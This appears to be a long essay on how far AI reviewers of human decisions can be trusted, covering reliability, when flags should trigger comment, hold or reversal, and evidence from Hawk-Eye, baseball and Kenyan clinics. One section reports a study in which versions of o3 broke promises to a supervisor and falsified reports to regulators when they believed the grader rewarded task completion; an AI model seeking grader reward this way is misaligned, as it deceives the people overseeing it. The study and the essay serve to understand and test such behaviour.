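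Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended the idea to computer simulations. A simulation may involve too many steps for any human to check. If justification required checking them all, nobody could be justified in believing the result. Their *computational reliabilism* requires only that the simulation be reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against its mathematics and against the world, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán has since applied the view to machine learning.

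Opponents of this view argue that people need to see how the algorithm reached its output. Durán replies that this is circular, because it justifies the output by appealing to the functions that produced it. Knowing that a network measured the distance between a suspect's eyes doesn't make the suspect more likely to be a criminal, but it does give a court an excellent reason to ignore the network. An explanation can therefore discredit a reviewer even when it can't vindicate one, and Durán grants something close to this in a footnote.

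Reliabilism must specify which of a reviewer's judgements count towards its track record, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. A reviewer can judge 89 of 100 decisions correctly and still be wrong in more than half of its flags if mistakes in those decisions are fairly rare. A clinician who sees one of those flags is therefore not justified in believing it on the overall record alone, and needs some way to tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

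A reason can do that if the clinician can check it, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the machine. Jacovi and Miller compare this to a doctor who cites studies. As long as the studies are respectable and support the doctor's claim, patients don't have to understand them. Similarly, a clinician can check a warning that says "the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy" by opening the record. A warning that says "I compared the prescription with all the guidelines" gives the clinician nothing to check. The elaborate records in Chen and colleagues' experiment consisted largely of statements like this, and some of them were false.

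To be trustworthy, a reviewer needs a track record or checkable reasons, but not necessarily both. Tennis players can't check Hawk-Eye's reconstruction of the ball's path from the animation it shows, but the system deserves reliance because its measured error is a few millimetres. In other cases, no track record is possible. When a reviewer objects that a judge gave too large a reduction for an apology, no later event can show who was right, so the reviewer's only support is a reason the judge can examine, such as a contrary ruling from last month.

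Reliability may not be enough when the decision affects someone's rights. *Why reliabilism is not enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns whether a belief is well founded, from moral justification. A defendant could accept that a bail algorithm is usually right and still object that the court owes them a justification for the decision in their own case.

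### Aims that bend the verdict

A competent reviewer can give a bad verdict because it is pursuing a goal other than judging well. Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

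Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

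The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. When the documents set users against leadership, or either group against an invented European law, the later versions behaved much like the earlier ones. Training had made the model more sensitive to the grader, but not to authority in general.

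An AI reviewer with this tendency would flag whatever it expected its grader to count as a mistake. If it believed that graders liked long lists of criticisms, it would write long lists. It might also pass every test of its competence, because the grader's wishes are easy to guess in a test. The evidence for this danger is indirect. These versions of o3 had no safety training, they were writing code, not reviewing work, and o3 is well behind current models. But developers train reviewers with graders too, so the finding gives them a reason to test a reviewer on cases where the right answer would not please the grader.

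Good aims are not strictly necessary. Hawk-Eye has no aims, and the sexist employer has bad ones, but his staff can still rely on him as long as the law is enforced and he knows it. An organisation could likewise rely safely on a reviewer that aimed only to please its grader, but only while the grader rewarded the right things and the reviewer always expected a check. The organisation would have to pay for the checks indefinitely.

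### After the reviewer is in use

A reviewer should also resist manipulation, because the people whose work it checks may have a motive to influence its verdict in ways other than doing the work well. This protection is unnecessary if nobody has the motive or the opportunity to influence the reviewer.

Letting people contest a reviewer's finding is useful because they may know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that the defendant has a job to go back to. Successful challenges also show the organisation where the reviewer raises false alarms. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and Miller use as a source of possible contracts, include redress among their requirements. But models tend to change their answers when a user argues with them, so a clinician who could appeal only to the same model might get a correct finding overturned. A finding is also hard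 to contest if the reviewer gives no reason for it.

An automated reviewer can deserve reliance even if nobody can appeal against its judgements. Hawk-Eye does in tennis, because its error is small and everyone knows roughly how small. People need a way to contest a reviewer's judgements when it often lacks relevant facts or when its false alarms do serious harm. But challenges reveal only some of the reviewer's faults, because nobody challenges a warning that never appeared.

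Continued testing can find those missed mistakes. The clinic would need specialists to examine a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer did not flag. If they examine 300 and find no mistakes, the clinic can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged decisions are mistaken. Since most unflagged decisions are correct, this is tedious work, and a busy clinic will be tempted to skip it.

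Test results can also become outdated as patients and guidelines change, or when a supplier replaces the model behind the reviewer. Jacovi and Miller point out that cases from actual use are the most realistic evidence about a system, but that they often lack reliable answers and can't be chosen in advance. A prepared test set can include reliable answers and focus on a rare but dangerous error, such as a tenfold overdose, but it may not resemble the clinic's ordinary work. An organisation therefore has reason to use both.

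Biewer and colleagues propose a form of monitoring that doesn't need the right answers. They imagine a university that scores applicants by computer. A monitor compares an applicant's score with the scores that similar applicants would get, and alerts a member of staff if the scores differ by more than the difference between the applicants allows. Formally, the distance between two outputs must not exceed *f*(*d*), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and *f* is a limit agreed in advance. A clinic could use the same method to check that its reviewer gives two nearly identical prescriptions the same colour. A reviewer that made the same mistake every time would pass, so this method can only supplement tests with known answers.

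A fixed program that compares sentences with an unchanged law hardly needs retesting. Almost any reviewer built on a language model does.

### Who reviews the reviewer?

All this testing invites an old objection. If human judgement needs a reviewer because it is fallible, the reviewer is fallible too, and so is whoever tests it. The argument has five premises:

1. An organisation is justified in relying on a reviewer only if it has good reason to think the reviewer trustworthy.
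2. Only a check of some kind can supply that reason, such as a test, an inspection, an expert's opinion or another AI system.
3. A check supplies a good reason only if the organisation is justified in relying on the check.
4. The organisation is justified in relying on the check only if a further check supports it, and the same is true of every further check.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks, and checks that vouch for one another in a circle support nothing.

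It follows that no organisation is ever justified in relying on a reviewer.

A reliabilist like Goldman rejects the first premise, holding that people are justified in believing a reliable reviewer even if they can't show that it is reliable. This blocks the argument but does little to help a hospital decide which reviewer to buy. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act responsibly can't simply assume that a system's results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Durán and Formanek also disagree with Goldman. They want scientists to give reasons for thinking their methods reliable, and they accept that this creates a chain. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is only as reliable as the random number generator that places the first residents. They admit they can't say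 where the chain ends.

The second premise is hard to deny if "check" includes everything from reading a program's rule to auditing its results. The third also looks sound. Jacovi and Miller make much the same point when they say that trust based on a system's behaviour is really trust in how someone evaluated it. The fifth is plausible too, at least for AI systems that learned the same errors from the same textbooks and approve one another's work.

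The fourth premise, that every check is as doubtful as the thing it checks, is the weak one. For some tasks, tests with known answers end the regress. Researchers who plant an error in a clinical trial report know that it is there, and seeing whether the reviewer mentioned it is far easier than finding it. An engineer can test a line-calling system by placing a ball on the court and measuring its position with a ruler. The ruler could be wrong, but the remaining doubt is too small to affect the decision.

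Højmark and colleagues used the same strategy on a harder problem, since nobody can look up a model's aims. Before applying their method to o3, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. In three of the four sets of coding tasks, however, it found that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers concluded that they had trained this model imperfectly, not that the method had failed. They had decent grounds, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users. But they still faced the regress, because they had to judge whether the method or the model was at fault.

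Tests with known answers also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant, and some accepted answers are wrong, as the physicists found when they rechecked their own solutions. When there is no known answer, such as when judging which of two condolence letters is kinder, an organisation can test a reviewer only against the opinions of people, whose own judgement on such matters nobody has tested. The same problem applies to human reviewers, so it is no reason to prefer them to an AI.

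## How much power the reviewer should have when it disagrees

An AI reviewer can be reliable in general and still be wrong about a particular decision. The organisation that runs it therefore has to settle in advance whether a disagreement should add a comment, put the decision on hold or reverse it. Simple arithmetic narrows that choice considerably.

### When automatic reversal reduces mistakes

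Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give an antibiotic, and suppose that the software reverses every decision the reviewer flags. This corrects the mistakes that the reviewer catches, but spoils the correct decisions that it wrongly flags. With base rate of mistakes *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, reversal reduces mistakes only if:

*bh* > (1 − *b*)*f*

The left side is the share of all decisions that reversal corrects, and the right side is the share that it makes wrong, so more than half of the flags must be right.

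Suppose a reviewer flags 90 per cent of mistaken decisions and 10 per cent of correct ones, and a clinic reverses every decision the reviewer flags. A careless clinic that makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions would correct 180 of them but introduce 80 new ones among its 800 correct decisions, so its mistakes would fall from 200 to 100. A careful clinic that makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions would correct 18 of them but introduce 98 new ones among its 980 correct decisions, so its mistakes would rise from 20 to 100.

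Automatically reversing every yes-or-no decision the reviewer flags has the same result as full automation, because the reviewer's answer always becomes the final one. This reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so both clinics end up with 100 mistakes.

If the false alarm rate is 1 per cent instead of 10, reversal spoils only about 10 correct decisions in the careful clinic, and mistakes fall from 20 to 12. Reversal corrects as many decisions as it spoils when the base rate of mistakes is *f* / (*f* + *h*), where *f* is the false alarm rate and *h* is the hit rate. That is 10 per cent for the first reviewer and 1.1 per cent for the improved one. Raising the hit rate would have helped far less, because even a reviewer that caught every mistake would leave the careful clinic with 98 mistakes if its false alarm rate stayed at 10 per cent.

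Many decisions have more than two options, so a reviewer can correctly identify a mistake but propose the wrong replacement. On the altered Chinese judgments, for example, even the best models were less reliable at correcting errors than at spotting them. If the improved reviewer proposed the right replacement for half of the mistakes it caught, it would correct 9 decisions in the careful clinic and spoil 10.

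The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. If a mistake left standing does harm *M* and a wrongly reversed decision does harm *F*, reversal is worthwhile when *bhM* > (1 − *b*)*fF*. In the careful clinic, with 10 per cent false alarms, *M* must therefore be at least 5.4 times *F*. It could well be if the doctor has sent home a patient with chest pain and reversal only means a few more hours of tests. In the careless clinic, reversal stops being worthwhile once *F* is more than 2.25 times *M*, as it might be if a false alarm sent a healthy patient to surgery.

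### Comment, hold or reverse

A hold brings in someone who can take sides. Suppose that a second doctor looks at every flagged case and decides 90 per cent of them correctly, whether the first doctor or the reviewer was right. For 1,000 decisions, the results are:

| Mistaken decisions | False alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Mistakes after reversal | Mistakes after a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
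| 200 | 10% | 260 | 69% | 100 | 46 |
| 200 | 1% | 188 | 96% | 28 | 39 |
| 20 | 10% | 116 | 16% | 100 | 14 |
| 20 | 1% | 28 | 65% | 12 | 5 |

Holding works better than reversal except where 96 per cent of the flags are right, because there the second doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, rejects more good corrections than bad ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, reversal is best when the share of flags that are right exceeds the second doctor's accuracy, here 90 per cent. When that share is below the doctor's error rate, here 10 per cent, a second look does more harm than good, and it is better to leave the decision alone. Between those two figures, a hold is best.

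The second looks also take time. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the careless clinic needs fewer than two for each mistake it prevents, while the careful clinic needs about 18. The 90 per cent figure may be optimistic, since flagged cases are likely to be harder than average and the second doctor may share the first one's habits.

When a hold would do more harm than good, a comment may still be useful if the person can check it quickly, as with an allergy listed in the patient's record. The reviewer should also do no more than comment when it has no standard for calling the decision a mistake, as with the judge who took a year off a sentence for an apology.

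Tennis is a good case for letting the reviewer reverse a decision, because the call has only two options and nobody on court has a better view of the ball than the cameras. Few professional decisions meet both conditions, but some parts of them do. A prison term above a fixed legal maximum is nearly as clear an error, although a judge would still need to choose the new term. An organisation can also give one reviewer different powers over different cases. In Rambachan's bail data, letting an algorithm decide only the cases of very high or very low risk was a safer choice than letting it decide them all.

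A hold does more harm when the decision is urgent. If the decision can't wait for the second doctor, the organisation has to choose in advance which answer applies in the meantime, and it should usually be the one that is easier to undo. It is reasonable to start a drip that a nurse can stop in ten minutes, but not to send the patient home.

When an action is irreversible, such as an amputation, the reviewer can reasonably have the power to stop it but not to start it. An amputation that was wrongly postponed can be done the next day, unless the infection is spreading so fast that the delay also does irreversible harm. The same reasoning supports making it hard for one person to override the reviewer's decision to stop. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an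 English theme park, in which five people were seriously hurt after a person overruled a computerised safety system. If the system had been wrong, obeying it would have delayed the passengers by a few minutes.

### Peer, authority or instrument

A doctor who sees a flag also has to decide what to believe, and philosophers disagree about how people should respond to disagreement. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. *Conciliation* is the view that each should move towards the other's opinion. On its strictest version, the equal weight view, each should think the other is as likely to be right as themselves.

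Defenders of *steadfastness* reply that a person who has reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep their conclusion, since someone else's mistake doesn't make that reasoning any less correct. But the person who made the mistake feels just as sure. A third response is *deference*. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that if I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what another person believes than by working it out myself, that person's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them.

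If the reviewer's error rates are known, the doctor can use them to work out how much a flag should lower their confidence. A flag multiplies the odds that the decision is mistaken by *h*/*f*, which is 9 for a reviewer with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. A doctor who was 80 per cent sure of a decision should now think it 69 per cent likely to be wrong. The figure is 16 per cent for a doctor who was 98 per cent sure, and just under 1 per cent for one who was 99.9 per cent sure. Depending on how sure the doctor was, the same flag can therefore be a good reason to give way or hardly a reason to hesitate. The calculation assumes that doctors are right as often as they feel sure, and that the reviewer's error rates hold for cases like this one.

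An AI reviewer is seldom the doctor's peer, because the two rarely have the same evidence. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which prevent further clots but can cause bleeding. The doctor, Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. PE-TER can compare the patient's data with those of many similar patients, but Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard how much the patient fears another bleed.

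The case for treating the system as an authority rests on its accuracy. According to Pozzi and colleagues, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor who cares only about getting the diagnosis right should align it with that of a superior AI system, although this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Some evidence supports deferring to the system. Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. One reason is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that this tendency appears in 75 per cent of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

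In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows why overruling a more accurate system is hard. It describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, working with doctors who diagnose 80 per cent correctly, and discusses how often the doctors could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The independent pair discussed earlier had the same error rates, and the machine was right in 69 per cent of their disagreements. Doctors who settle fewer than 69 per cent of such disagreements correctly would do better to follow the tool every time.

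But accuracy alone doesn't justify complete deference. Pozzi and colleagues use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of authority, under which an authority's word is a reason to disregard any other evidence one has. If Parker treated PE-TER as this kind of authority, Parker would have to disregard what the patient said about bleeding, even though PE-TER never had that information. An umpire loses nothing by deferring to Hawk-Eye, because the umpire knows nothing about where the ball landed that the cameras missed.

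It makes more sense to treat the reviewer as an instrument. When a thermometer contradicts a doctor's hand on a patient's forehead, the doctor weighs the reading by how accurate such thermometers are. A good enough instrument should settle the question on its own, as Hawk-Eye does for line calls in tennis.

Like a colleague and unlike a thermometer, a language model can give reasons and answer objections. Its reasons are useful when they can be checked, but its replies to objections are worth much less, because models tend to back down when challenged. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors' input can move the leading models in either direction. A doctor who argues with the reviewer until it withdraws its warning has therefore learned little about who was right.

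### A second doctor for every disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021) make the best-known proposal for medicine in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They start from second opinions between doctors. Patients or colleagues may request one, and some procedures, such as German breast cancer screening, require one. The doctor in charge makes the final diagnosis but must justify rejecting a colleague's opinion. The two doctors can usually meet this requirement by exchanging reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more tests.

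Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor can't exchange reasons with a diagnostic AI system. The system finds correlations in its training data and can't be persuaded by medical reasons. Some methods list the features that most influenced its output, but the doctor has to interpret the list, which brings in the assumptions that the second opinion was supposed to test. The doctor can neither confirm the system's diagnosis nor explain what is wrong with it, but still has to answer for the decision.

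Their solution is the *rule of disagreement*, which requires a second doctor's opinion only when the system contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. So the system can hold up a decision but never reverse it. In the careless clinic, with 10 per cent false alarms, the second doctor would see 260 patients out of 1,000, and mistakes would fall from 200 to 46. The rule therefore gives much of the benefit of getting a second opinion for every patient, with about a quarter of the work.

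To show why accuracy isn't enough, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with the doctor's diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel claim that the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The example is less convincing than they suggest, because the colleague's record is still a strong reason to think the diagnosis is right. The doctor could adopt it and take responsibility for doing so, but couldn't blame the colleague if it turned out to be wrong.

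Their claim about reasons is also out of date. A language model can cite the evidence behind its objection and respond to a counterargument, which the systems they had in mind could not. If it points to an allergy in the record, the first doctor can settle the disagreement alone, and calling in a second one wastes time. The rule still makes sense when the objection rests on something the first doctor can't check.

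In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because the doctor and the system may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons, by coincidence, or through a shared mistake. They argue that if every disagreement requires a second doctor, so does every agreement, and the system then adds work instead of saving it.

They are right that agreement proves nothing, but that doesn't mean agreements and disagreements need the same check. In the careless clinic, 69 per cent of flagged decisions are mistaken, compared with 2.7 per cent of unflagged ones. Errors shared by the doctor and the reviewer would narrow this gap, but a clinic could estimate by how much by having a second doctor check a sample of the unflagged decisions instead of all of them.

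Pozzi and colleagues raise two practical objections. Calling a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, since the death rate without treatment can be as high as 30 per cent. The second doctor may also recommend a third treatment, leaving three opinions instead of two. The first objection is weaker in their own example, since the patient is stable and Parker plans to watch closely anyway, but it would be decisive for a patient with a large clot and falling blood pressure. The second applies to any choice among several treatments, and the rule gives no way to choose when all three opinions differ.

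They also think the rule rests on a misunderstanding of what disagreement is for. Parker might reconsider after PE-TER disagrees and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had proposed. A disagreement can also reveal that the two had different evidence or weighed the risk of bleeding differently. Looking for a middle option is good advice when treatments vary by degree, but not when the middle option suits nobody, as with half a course of antibiotics for a patient who either has a bacterial infection or doesn't. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. But a hospital's software has to do something when a disagreement occurs, so the hospital needs a default, even if doctors may depart from it.

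The rule works only if the doctor decides first. In a companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will consult the system first and then build a diagnosis to fit its answer. No disagreement would appear, so no second doctor would see the patient. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They also accept that the rule depends on having a second doctor. Where there is no doctor at all, they think the duty to provide care outweighs their worry about responsibility.

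### The danger of deference

A reviewer that can only comment has as much power as people give it. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 study posted on the medical preprint site medRxiv. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, with AI advice attached. When the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made that kind of choice in 49.4 per cent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was aligned. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

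The study tested advice that physicians saw before they had committed to an answer, whereas a reviewer responds to a decision already made. The veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to follow the machine, so physicians might resist a misleading review more often than misleading advice. The study also compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may be mistakes that the good advice prevented. The bad advice was also designed to mislead, unlike ordinary errors. Even so, a harmful decision rate near one half is alarming because the physicians were supposed to be the safeguard.

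Training may not be enough to protect physicians from incorrect AI advice. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those offered error-free suggestions.

Physicians don't always follow bad advice, however. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. If they had always followed the AI, the figure would have been 31.8 per cent. The AI had not been designed to give bad advice. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations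 had improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but it performed much worse in complex cases. A hospital that let it overrule doctors because of its overall record would have harmed the patients who were hardest to treat.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators judged 115 of the AI's responses in African primary care, or 7.8 per cent, potentially harmful. The clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. If the system had been able to carry out its own recommendations, all 115 would have reached the patient. The clinicians' power to refuse prevented a good deal of harm, but they still appeared to follow at least part of the advice in most cases.

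If people accept a reviewer's comments without checking them, the comments can add mistakes just as automatic reversal does. Suppose that doctors in the careful clinic follow half of the correct flags and half of the false ones, and that the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. They correct 9 mistakes and make 49 new ones, so the total number of mistakes rises from 20 to 60, even though the reviewer has no formal power over any decision. If they follow every flag, the total is 100, the same as with automatic reversal.

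Deferring to the reviewer also gives power to whoever controls it. A drug company that could steer the reviewer's advice towards its own product would still have to persuade physicians if the reviewer could only comment, but not if the reviewer could reverse prescriptions. A hospital that allows automatic reversal should therefore guard access to the reviewer's instructions at least as carefully as the right to prescribe.

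## How people behave when an AI system checks them

People may make different mistakes when they expect to be checked, but the calculations so far have treated their mistakes as fixed. A line judge who expects a public correction may call the ball differently, and a clinician who expects a warning may take more care or less. The best evidence comes from tennis and baseball, where cameras show what the right call was, and from the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult.

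### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could measure officials' mistakes in the same way with and without review. They compared 109 men's singles matches in which players could not challenge calls with 589 in which they could, all from 2005 to 2008. The ball-tracking data did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from the course of play. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. Challenge records showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

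Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Each estimate is uncertain on its own. The 95 per cent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.1 to 16.3 points for the first change and from −11.4 to 4.0 for the second. The evidence is stronger when the two sides of the line are compared. The change in the share of wrong calls just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 millimetres inside it by 14.5 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 25.9.

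Nearly all the matches without review came before those with it, so something else might have changed in the meantime. When Almog and colleagues used only events played under both systems, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points, and chance could explain a difference of that size. However, a leading official told them that umpires' training, assessment and instructions had stayed the same. The researchers also found a similar pattern within single matches, where differences between years don't matter. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls in. After it reversed an "in" call, they became less likely to do so, but the effect was weaker.

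There is no sign that officials took less care because Hawk-Eye would correct them. When the ball landed within 100 millimetres of the line, they made mistakes on about 14 per cent of calls without review and 1.1 percentage points fewer with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper's 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, made the stronger claim that review reduced mistakes overall. The results also varied by kind of shot. Officials seem to have improved on slower shots, but their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line.

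### Why the remedy matters

In tennis, a mistaken "out" call can cause more trouble for the official than a mistaken "in" call. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call, the point is over and the challenger usually wins it. When it reverses an "out" call, the chair umpire has to decide the interrupted point by judging whether the player could have returned the ball. That ruling can start a second argument in front of the whole stadium. An official can avoid this by calling doubtful balls in.

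Officials' wish to avoid being overruled explains the pattern less well. Players got 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls corrected, but only 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who only wanted fewer reversals would have called more doubtful balls out. Almog and colleagues can't separate the effect of officials' dislike of contentious rulings from the effects of embarrassment or of learning about their own errors, but an explanation based on the remedy for a mistaken call fits the direction of the change best.

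The same thing could happen in a clinic. Suppose a clinician can clear a warning about a missing test with one click, but has to have an awkward conversation with the patient to clear a warning about an unnecessary one. The clinician then has a reason to order more tests from the start, even if the reviewer is equally accurate about both mistakes.

An organisation that ignores such responses will misjudge what a reviewer is worth. Almog and colleagues calculated how many mistakes Hawk-Eye would have left standing if officials had gone on making the same mistakes as before, and compared this with what happened. Per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line, the uncorrected mistakes were:

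| | Wrongly in | Wrongly out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Review, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Review, as officials behaved | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If mistaken "in" and "out" calls do equal harm and correcting them has no drawbacks, the officials' response made review about 32 per cent more valuable. But it also left more mistaken "in" calls. If one of those does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the response made review less valuable.

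Officials' response to being checked can decide whether the system is worth buying. In the researchers' hypothetical example, Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 for a week on one court, a mistaken "out" call costs $400, and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000. The benefit is about $51,800 if officials' behaviour stays fixed, but only about $46,000 if their response is included. A hospital might well consider a missed heart attack ten times as bad as an unnecessary night on a ward. An AI reviewer that made doctors quicker to send patients home could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes and still do harm if more heart attacks were missed.

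### Baseball's new strike zone

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge that call, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The system overturned 54 per cent of challenged calls in its first season, and catchers succeeded far more often than batters (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*).

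Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million umpires' calls from 2015 to 2026. They separately measured where umpires drew the edge of the zone and how sharply umpires distinguished pitches on either side of it. These correspond closely to a reviewer's threshold and sensitivity. In 2026 the edge moved inwards more than expected from earlier trends, while the sharpness stayed on its trend.

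Umpires made fewer mistakes mainly by calling fewer strikes. From 2015 to 2025, they wrongly called strikes on 42 per cent of ordinary fastballs just outside the zone, but in 2026 they did so on only 25 per cent. The share of fastballs just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls stayed at 15 per cent. For changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13 to 18 per cent. Umpires had also tended to give batters with many All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, and this gap narrowed.

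Review may not have caused these changes. The league also redefined the zone in 2026, and every umpire came under the new system at once, so there was no comparison group. The pattern of challenges suggests that the new zone mattered more than fear of reversal. The fielding team, which challenges called balls, challenged 31 to 65 per cent of those that were wrong by one to three inches. The batting team, which challenges called strikes, challenged 19 to 30 per cent of those that were wrong by the same margin. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals would therefore have called more strikes, not fewer.

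Review seems to influence umpires within a game. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues in which uneven pressure from challenges shifted umpires' thresholds. Lee and colleagues also found that after the system overturned a call, umpires tended to move the relevant edge of their strike zone in the right direction for the rest of the game. This shift was clear only when the overturned call was a ball, and they could not detect it at the start of the umpire's next game. A few public corrections may have had no lasting effect, or one too small to measure.

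### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

A clinician who sees an AI Consult warning can change the decision before it takes effect, unlike an umpire. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The software also checked the other clinicians' notes but didn't show them the results. A panel of 108 doctors then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

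Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When two doctors graded the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. This disagreement makes the results less precise, but it doesn't favour either group, because the graders didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

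Switching the tool on was not enough to achieve this. In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors did not clearly fall. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, and coached clinicians individually. It also told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who couldn't.

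The reported benefit therefore comes from the software and the management campaign together. A clinic that bought only the software might see little improvement. Penda used its ranking for coaching and recognition, which came close to surveillance of staff. If clinicians' jobs had depended on the figures, they might have cleared alerts without thinking.

### A trial with patients' health as the measure

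Fewer errors in the notes should eventually lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide most of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

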